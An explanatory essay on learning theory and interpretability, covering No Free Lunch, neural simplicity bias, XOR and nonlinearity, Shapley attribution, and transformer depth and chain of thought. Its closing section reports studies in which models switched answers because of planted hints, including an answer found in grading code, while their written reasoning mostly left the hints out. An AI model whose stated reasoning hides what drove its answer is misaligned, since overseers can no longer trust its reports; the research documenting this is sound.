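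Real predictors have limited time, and so do the processes they predict. Legg noted that his main theorem still holds if complexity includes running time as well as length, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as fast to produce. By this measure, the short predictor described above is complex because it is so slow. A general predictor must therefore be long or slow. Legg thought a realistic theory would have to limit both the predictor and the source, and perhaps consider how quickly the predictor learns. He called this "a much more difficult analysis problem" and left it open.

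### No Free Lunch

Legg's argument shows that every predictor does badly on at least one sequence, while the No Free Lunch theorems concern average performance over all possible problems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the versions for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. If every possible way of labelling the examples counts equally, every learning algorithm gets, on average, exactly half of the unseen yes-or-no cases right.

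Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is either hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and now has to guess about the other two. There are four possible truths about the last two kinds. Compare a learner that expects the pattern to continue with a contrary learner that expects the opposite:

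| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors if the guess is "neither is tasty" | Errors if the guess is "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets one of the two untried kinds wrong on average, and so would a learner that made any other guess, because a guess about either kind is right under two of the four possible labellings. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen cases, because exactly half of all labellings agree with a given guess about a given case.

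Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation: they hold back some of the data, test each method on them, and keep the best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist who keeps the worst method instead. The theorems imply that, over all possible problems, each scientist does better than the other equally often.

The obvious objection is that the average treats all labellings as equally likely, which makes learning impossible. The label of each new case is then like a fresh coin flip, whatever came before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorem doesn't show all algorithms to be equally good, because Wolpert gives no reason to weight all problems equally. They accept a weaker statement, which requires no average. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm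 succeeds. Every learner therefore needs a bias, meaning a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others.

Wolpert says he never meant to recommend the equal weighting. He uses it to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. A world that is not uniformly random could still favour the contrary learner, so non-randomness alone doesn't explain why neural networks succeed. An explanation must show what real problems have in common and that networks have a matching bias.

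### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the common property is having a short description. Very few random strings have one. At most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more, and each further bit halves that limit. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to show that real labels do have short descriptions. If a network usually gives the right label a high probability, a file can record the labels in far fewer bits than a plain list. To the size of this file, they added the sizes of the compressed network and the code to unpack it. For standard collections of photographs, the total was still well below the size of the list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

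A network's bias is harder to identify, because large networks are flexible enough to learn almost anything. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of training images with random ones. Ordinary image networks still memorized nearly all the random labels, but did no better than chance on new images. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images. A network could therefore fit the correctly labeled images in a vast number of ways that would fail on new images, but training mostly avoids these.

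Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, investigated this with functions small enough to study in detail. Each function gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity K with a standard compression method, since nobody can compute the true description length.

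The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But the probability that the random network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These two effects cancel, so a network with random weights is about as likely to compute a fairly simple function as a complex one. For example, there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 40, but each is about a million times less likely.

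Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half of the 128 strings and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, they weakened it by starting from more widely spread random weights. These networks did significantly worse on simple targets, and all the networks did badly on very complex ones. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the bias directly. A similar change made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and photographs, although the researchers could measure complexity only crudely in those tests.

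Language models have a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences that come from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is i × (i + 2) for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Training text may explain part of this, since people write many simple sequences. But at least some of the bias is there before training, because untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive strings far more often than coin flips would.

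The bias also appears across different kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks made good predictions for new cases even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Keeping a network's weights small, a common part of training, may strengthen the preference for simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that this already acts as a strong preference for functions that short programs can compute.

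Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that calling this bias "simplicity" makes it sound better justified than it is. Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns the whole set of functions a learner can choose from. If that set is limited enough, good results on the training data probably carry over to new cases, whatever the data are like. Large neural networks don't meet this condition, as the experiment with random labels showed. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The claim that simple functions predict well is therefore an assumption about the data.

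That seems right, and it fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that the bias helped only when the target was simple. But people can test the assumption, and it holds for the photographs and tables that Goldblum and colleagues compressed. People assembled these collections because they expected to find a pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the way people gather and organise data may explain some of the simplicity. It is less clear how far this applies to internet text, which people collect much less selectively.

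Even where the assumption holds, it concerns which answer a network gives to each input, not how the network computes that answer. "Always answer no" is about the simplest possible function, but a network of the size Mingard and colleagues used, with ten layers of up to 40 neurons, still has more than 13,000 weights when it computes that function.

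## Why a linear function is not enough, and what nonlinearity costs

The bank's formula for scoring loan applicants was linear, so every fact made a fixed contribution to the score. But linear functions can't do even some very small tasks. A useful network therefore needs nonlinearities, which means its inputs no longer have fixed contributions.

### Why linear layers collapse into one

Written as a formula, the linearity of a function f means that, for all inputs x and y and all numbers a and b,

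f(ax + by) = a·f(x) + b·f(y)

The inputs can be single numbers or lists of numbers. For lists, each output of a linear function is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a table of weights (a matrix) describes the function completely. Applying the matrix A to the list x gives Ax. Most layers also add a list of constants c, which gives Ax + c. Such a function is strictly called "affine", but people in the field usually call it linear too.

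Suppose a second layer applies a matrix B and adds constants d, with no nonlinearity in between. Together, the two layers compute

B(Ax + c) + d = (BA)x + (Bc + d)

If one linear layer computes Ax + c and the next multiplies the result by B and adds d, the output is BAx + (Bc + d). BA is one matrix and Bc + d is one list of constants, so a single layer could do the same work. For example, if the first layer doubles a number and adds 1, and the second triples the result and subtracts 2, the output is 3(2x + 1) − 2 = 6x + 1. Any number of further layers can be merged the same way, so a hundred linear layers can't compute anything that one layer can't.

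### The XOR problem

XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works this way. A linear threshold function outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Early neural networks called perceptrons made their decisions this way. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert noted that no linear threshold function computes XOR, and their 1969 book *Perceptrons* made the example famous.

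The proof needs only four inequalities. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, each input sets one condition:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ > t |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ > t |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. Dropping the threshold doesn't help. Kang shows in *Deep feedforward networks* that the weighted sum plus constant that comes closest to XOR outputs 0.5 for every input.

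Two ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem:

XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) give this network and point out that XOR equals OR minus AND. The second neuron computes AND, but the first counts the ones, so it outputs 2 for (1, 1), where OR would be 1. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives OR, and subtracting it again gives XOR, which is why its weight is −2. Even in a network of two neurons, the most natural description doesn't match the neurons one for one.

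People could design such weights by hand in 1969, but according to *Breaking Through*, they had no broadly effective way to train networks with more than one layer.

### What depth adds

If both inputs of the XOR network receive the same number x, its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Mathematicians call this the tent map. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one copy of the network can feed directly into another because the output always lies between 0 and 1.

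As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second copy rises and falls once. It rises and falls again as x goes from ½ to 1. Two copies therefore produce four straight pieces, three produce eight, and k copies produce 2ᵏ. Twenty copies, which use 40 neurons in total, produce more than a million pieces.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses the number of linear pieces in a function to prove that some functions need depth. Adding two functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give p × q. Neurons within a layer only add to each other, so a network with few layers needs many neurons to produce many pieces. Telgarsky's test case is a row of 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labeled 0 and 1 alternately. For k = 43, a deep network of 172 neurons labels every point correctly,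 while any network with two layers of up to 524,288 neurons each gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

Nobody needs to label trillions of alternating points, but the same construction has a practical use. *Neural Approximation by Function Composition* (2026) starts from a classical result: if T is the tent map, the sum

x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …

approaches x². For x = ¼, the terms shown give ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 = 1/16, which is exactly right. Each further copy of the tent map cuts the largest error to a quarter. A network that can square can also multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

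These constructions show that depth makes exponentially complicated functions possible, but they rely on carefully chosen weights, and ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such functions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of how they are divided into layers. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) counts the pieces in a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images, for networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for a network of 60 neurons, and stayed far below the theoretical maximum during training.

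### Universal approximation

A well-known theorem states that, for any continuous function on a limited range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) approximates the function to within that margin over the whole range. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* states that the theorem holds for a continuous nonlinearity if and only if the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. Squaring, for instance, is a polynomial, and a hidden layer of squaring neurons can produce only quadratic functions, no matter how many neurons it has.

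With ReLU and a single input, it is easy to see why the theorem is true. Any continuous curve can be closely approximated by a chain of short straight pieces, and each ReLU neuron can supply one bend. For x² between 0 and 1, a chain of 1,024 equal pieces is off by at most about one four-millionth. One hidden layer needs 1,024 neurons to produce this chain, while ten tent maps produce exactly the same chain with a total of 20 neurons and some extra connections to carry the running sum.

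The theorem doesn't specify how many neurons a task requires, and with many inputs the number can be astronomical. Hutter's slides, *Universality of Neural Networks*, treat the number of neurons needed and which functions a network can learn as questions separate from universality. Training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist. The theorem also takes the target function as given, whereas a real network has only examples. Its guarantee applies only within the chosen range. A sufficiently large lookup table can also approximate any continuous function, so we can infer little from universality about intelligence or about how hard a network is to explain.

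### Contributions that don't add up

In a linear function, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds w₁ to the output. In the XOR network, the same change adds 1 if x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 if x₂ is 1, so we can't say how much x₁ contributes without specifying x₂.

One popular way around this is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its inputs. They start with every input at a baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) illustrates the need for this with the word "not", whose importance in a sentence depends on the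 other words. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

For XOR, take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | +1 | −1 |
| x₂ first | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs get a value of zero, although changing either one alone would reverse the answer. The arithmetic is correct, because the output is the same as at the baseline and there is no difference to divide between the inputs. But most people who see a zero next to an input will conclude that it doesn't matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant inputs can get a value of zero with other functions too, and that irrelevant inputs can get nonzero values.

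Inputs with equal Shapley values can also have unequal effects on the output. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. At (1, 1, 1), each input has a Shapley value of 1, but a small change in x₂ or x₃ changes the output twice as much as the same change in x₁.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about all methods of this type, whose scores add up to the change in output and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such a method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, though the theorem doesn't say that this happens every time. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, because running the model on altered inputs can then work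 better. For XOR at (1, 1), two extra runs show that changing either input alone reverses the answer.

Another remedy is to report interactions as well as individual contributions. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) does this for language models. For XOR, the interaction is the effect of switching on both inputs minus the effects of switching on each alone, or 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. The individual effects and the interaction together describe XOR completely, and Liu (2023) writes this description in *Reading Perceptrons* as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

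The difficulty is the number of possible interactions. Each of n inputs can be in or out of a group, so there are 2ⁿ groups. That is about a million for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰ for a text of 100 words. Those 100 words form only 4,950 pairs, but looking only at pairs misses any effect that depends on three or more words together. The same count applies to the neurons inside a network if someone wants to know what each one contributes.

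A different nonlinearity may make networks easier to explain. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), researchers had long treated the blocks of ordinary neurons in language models as units they couldn't take apart, because of the nonlinear step. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a function such as ReLU. One such neuron can compute XOR as (x₁ − x₂)·(x₁ − x₂). Inputs to a single layer interact only in pairs, and researchers can read directly from the weights which pairs interact and how strongly. Pearce and colleagues report that these layers perform competitively. Stacking the layers lets larger groups of inputs interact, though, and two layers can already combine four inputs.

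### A separate linear map for each input

A ReLU network has no single set of contributions, but it has an exact one near almost any particular input. A small enough change in the input doesn't switch any neuron between passing its sum on and outputting zero, unless a neuron's sum is exactly zero. While no neuron switches, the network contains only weighted sums, which collapse into one. The XOR network has three such regions:

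| Region | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ below 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Near (0.2, 0.3), both inputs have a weight of 1, and near (0.9, 0.8), both have a weight of −1. The exceptions are inputs on a border between regions. These are usually rare, but in this network three of the four XOR inputs lie on a border.

Large language models mostly use smooth nonlinearities, so they don't have exactly straight pieces. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless reproduced a model's output for a given text with a linear map. The nonlinear steps in these models multiply a number by a factor that depends on the input. Golden calculated these factors for one text and then held them constant, which leaves only linear operations.

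The function x·x illustrates this. At x = 3, freezing one factor gives the linear function 3x, whose output of 9 is correct. At x = 4, the same function gives 12 instead of 16. Golden's maps behave similarly. For models from several families, the reconstructed output differed from the real one by only about one part in a million, but the map changes drastically a short distance from the original input, so every new text needs a new map.

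Exactness at a single input is easy to achieve, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary one because they come from the model's own calculation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and Golden could translate some of them into related words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

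Even so, these maps don't explain the model as a whole. For the version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the map for this seven-word prompt contains about 75 million numbers. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10³⁵ possible seven-token prompts, each with its own map. A collection of all these maps would still leave out the rule that determines which map applies to which input, and this rule contains all the nonlinearity. For the XOR network, the rule is to compare x₁ + x₂ with 0 and 1. For a language model, finding the frozen factors requires running the whole model. Golden found that a map has some use beyond its own prompt. In one test, Golden took the map that Qwen 3 used for "The Golden Gate", up to a middle layer, and mixed it into the same model's processing of a new prompt, "Here is a painting of the". The model then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge.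 Golden describes such tests as pilot results.

Averaging over many inputs gives a single map, but it can erase whatever depends on context. In the XOR network, weights of 1 in one region and −1 in another average to zero, as if the inputs had no effect. Averages can still be useful, as in the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each input number affects each output number. For each layer of a language model, the researchers averaged these tables over a thousand texts to find which words a given pattern of activity generally makes more likely. They call the tool approximate and incomplete.

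Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out that such an average favours patterns that have large effects and affect the output in much the same way in different contexts. They give the instruction "today is opposite day" as an example of context that changes how a model has to process everything else. The average is likely to lose effects that depend on such instructions.

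Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested how well one fixed linear map can replace part of a language model. Each layer has a block of ordinary neurons and an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. Balogh replaced one block of neurons at a time with the linear map that fitted it best, and measured the change in perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among). In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, most replacements in the middle layers raised perplexity by less than 3.5%. But in Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first block raised it by 513%.

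These models apparently use much less of their nonlinearity than they could, at least in the blocks Balogh replaced. But the attention mechanism and the other blocks stayed nonlinear in each test, and an average over many tokens can hide rare but important failures. It is also hard to predict where a model needs the nonlinearity, because the need depends more on the context than on the word. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which one block's nonlinearity had clearly mattered in a sample of Wikipedia. Of the 149 that appeared again in other articles, only 47 still met this standard, and the linear map did better for another 40.

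### Explicable programs and opaque linear models

Nonlinearity can't be the whole reason that networks are hard to explain, because ordinary computer programs are nonlinear too. A single if-statement is usually enough to break linearity, and the sorting program described earlier was both nonlinear and easy to explain. Minsky and Papert proved that a weighted sum of simple checks can't decide whether a figure on a grid of squares is in one piece, unless some checks involve more and more squares as the grid grows. But a short program can do it by tracing the figure's edges. The program needs to store only about two positions, which takes roughly 40 bits for a grid of a million squares.

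A nonlinear description can even be far shorter than a list of contributions. Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Minsky and Papert proved that a formula for parity in the style of x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ needs a term for every possible group of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million terms, and the weights double with each input added to a group, up to 524,288. Yet the rule fits in one sentence, and one layer of 20 ReLU neurons can carry it out. If s is the number of ones, the formula continues the pattern of the XOR network: ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

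Linear models can also be opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) disputes the common claim that they are always easier to interpret than neural networks. Lipton distinguishes three things people might want: to work through the whole calculation themselves in a reasonable time, to know what each part means, and to know that the training method works reliably. A person can't work through a large linear model in a reasonable time, as with the bank's formula with a million terms, but can work through a small neural network. Each linear map that Balogh fitted to GPT-2 Medium has about a million weights, so removing the nonlinearity didn't make those blocks readable.

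Linear models can also fail the second test. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk. People at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated, so the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. The weight is exact, but it doesn't have the meaning a reader would naturally give it.

Inputs that carry nearly the same information cause a related problem. If two thermometers always agree, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking of the inputs can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, so it applies to linear ones too.

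On the third test, linear models have a clear advantage, because training them provably reaches a unique best solution. Some questions about individual decisions are also easier to answer for linear models, such as how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision. For a linear threshold function with yes-or-no inputs, you can find this number by changing the inputs in order of their effect, largest first, until the answer flips. In a nonlinear network, two changes that would each flip the answer may cancel out when made together, as in XOR. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, questions of this kind are harder for neural networks in general than for linear models.

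Because a network is nonlinear, nobody can study its inputs or neurons one at a time and count on the results adding up. Nonlinearity does not by itself determine how many combinations of them a given network depends on. Programmers keep that number small in a program by dividing it into parts that exchange a few named values. The usual training objective for a network measures its errors and does not require such a division, so the trained network may or may not have a structure that people can describe briefly. If a network had learned parity, someone could list all of its million interactions correctly and still not notice that it only checks whether a number is odd.

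## Whether a model's reasoning runs in steps that can be read

A program for parity is easy to read because it works in order and keeps one named value, "odd so far" or "even so far", which it updates for each input. Some language models, called reasoning models, now write something that looks similar before answering a hard question. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. It leaves out the calculation the model does between one word and the next, so it doesn't fully show how the model reached its answer.

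### One pass through a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in its input. To update a token's list, each layer's attention mechanism combines information from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it, and a block of neurons processes the result. Because this information comes from the previous layer, each layer updates all the lists at the same time. A longer text adds more lists but no more layers. Kimi K3 uses 93 layers whether the text has ten words or a hundred thousand.

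After the last layer, the model adds one new token to its input and runs again. This is the only way a result from the last layer can get back to the first. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that a longer input makes the calculation wider, but only tokens the model writes make it deeper.

Whether depth matters depends on the task. Suppose a ball is under the first cup in a row, and someone keeps swapping pairs of cups. With two cups, the ball is back where it started after any even number of swaps. This is parity again, and the swaps can be counted in any order. With five cups, the order matters. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the ball from place 1 to place 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

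The obvious method is to follow the ball through one swap at a time, but there is a faster one. Take four swaps: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. One helper can work out what the first two swaps do to every place while another does the same for the last two. A third then combines their results:

| Starting place | After the first two swaps | Effect of the last two swaps alone | After all four |
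|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The ball goes from place 1 to place 3 and then, according to the third row, from 3 to 5. Each round of combining halves the number of pieces, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

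Complexity theorists use circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, to study whether a cleverer shortcut could work in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input's length, as in the halving method. In the smaller class TC⁰, the depth stays constant, but each operation may take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are 1. TC⁰ circuits can count, compute parity, and track three or four cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem with five cups is as hard as any in NC¹, so solving it in TC⁰ would make the two classes equal, and most theorists think they are different.

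A single pass of a transformer can be computed in TC⁰, provided its numbers have no more than about as many digits as it takes to write down a position in the text. If the classes differ, no such transformer can follow the ball through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. But by halving, 93 layers could in principle handle far more swaps than any real text contains.

Training doesn't seem to get that far. He and his colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to find the final arrangement of all five items in a version of the cup problem. Without written steps, the models succeeded only on short sequences, and their accuracy fell to chance on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer sequences before this happened.

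### What written steps add

A model that writes down the ball's place after every swap has much less to do in each pass. It finds the last place it wrote and the next swap, and applies one to the other. For the four swaps above, it writes 2, 3, 4, 5. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens. Here n is the length of the input:

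| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| Up to some power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer solves in a time bounded by a power of n |

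The proof of what transformers can do uses the text they write as a record of an ordinary computer's steps. Each written token records one step, including what the computer stored and where. When a later step needs the contents of some place in memory, the transformer uses attention to find the last token that changed it. So t steps of computation take t tokens. The limits on transformers come from simulating them on an ordinary computer, which takes roughly t² + n² time for t written tokens and an input of length n.

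These results concern which weights exist, and training may not find those weights. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and they expect very long chains to be impractical for large models. Still, small models behave much as the theory predicts. In experiments by He and colleagues, transformers that wrote the running result after each item solved sequences of every tested length, from 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were items failed.

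### Models that read in order

Transformers have rivals that read text in order and keep a memory of fixed size. In state-space models such as Mamba, each token changes the memory h by a linear rule:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Linear steps can be merged, just as linear layers can, so a computer doesn't have to work through the updates one at a time, even though the process resembles a person following the ball with their eyes. It can combine the updates in pairs, halving the number left each round. Designers choose linear updates largely because this makes training fast.

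They usually restrict the matrix A as well. In S4, an early example, A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A changes from token to token, but it only multiplies each number in memory by its own factor, and the order of those multiplications doesn't affect the result. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that both models stay within TC⁰, so reading in order gives them no advantage over a transformer on the five cups.

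A swap is itself a linear function, so the difficulty doesn't come from linearity. If five numbers record the cups, with a 1 for the cup holding the ball and a 0 for each empty cup, a swap exchanges two of the numbers. A linear model can therefore track the ball if each token can have its own matrix, with no restriction on how that matrix mixes the numbers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* describes a variant of this kind that learned the task. Each step of tracking the ball is thus linear in the mathematical sense, but the task still appears to need a depth that grows with the number of swaps.

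A single number can track parity if it starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 at each swap. Many linear models allow only factors between 0 and 1, which can shrink a number but never flip its sign. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues showed that suitable combinations of updates with factors between −1 and 1 can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that rounding errors can still let models limited to factors between 0 and 1 tell even lengths from odd ones, which they could not do with exact arithmetic.

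The same work includes a practical test in which the "cups" are variables in a program and some instructions swap two of them. Transformers with 275 million weights, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 instructions, did not fully learn the task even at those lengths. A linear recurrent model that allowed negative factors learned it at all of them and remained accurate up to roughly ten times the longest training length. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when variables only received new values, but with swaps their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A shortage of serial steps could explain this drop, but so could other mistakes that models make on very long inputs.

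### Unproved assumptions

The limits for five cups depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which nobody has proved. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states this as a condition of its theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that L is smaller than the classes NL and P to show that a logarithmic number of written tokens is too few for some problems.

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but not these:

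- OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October, as Lance Fortnow reports on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis said that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle takes a time exponential in the number of variables. The results about transformers don't use it.
- The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices give no extra power to a computer with logarithmic memory. It doesn't compare L with NL or P.
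- Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP in November. It concerns circuits that add and multiply, and Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't separate the ordinary classes.

Another paper from November, *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), lists the separation between TC⁰ and logarithmic memory as still unproved. NC¹ lies between the two, so a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would also have proved that separation.

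One version of the limit doesn't rest on an unproven assumption. If each number in the transformer has a fixed number of digits however long the text is, a single pass falls into a weaker class called AC⁰, which can't take majorities. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity, so such a transformer can't track the ball through arbitrarily many swaps, even with two cups, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

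### Planted hints

Written steps can therefore help a model reach its answer, but they don't necessarily give the real reasons for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A). The researchers read 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

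Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to C when the hint was added, the hint very probably caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

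*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on newer open models and scored the same chains in two ways. One score came from an automatic pipeline and the other from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge:

| Type of hint | Mentioned, according to the judge | Mentioned, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to consistency with an earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Someone's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
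| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer in the grading code | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained improperly | 79.4% | 88.4% |

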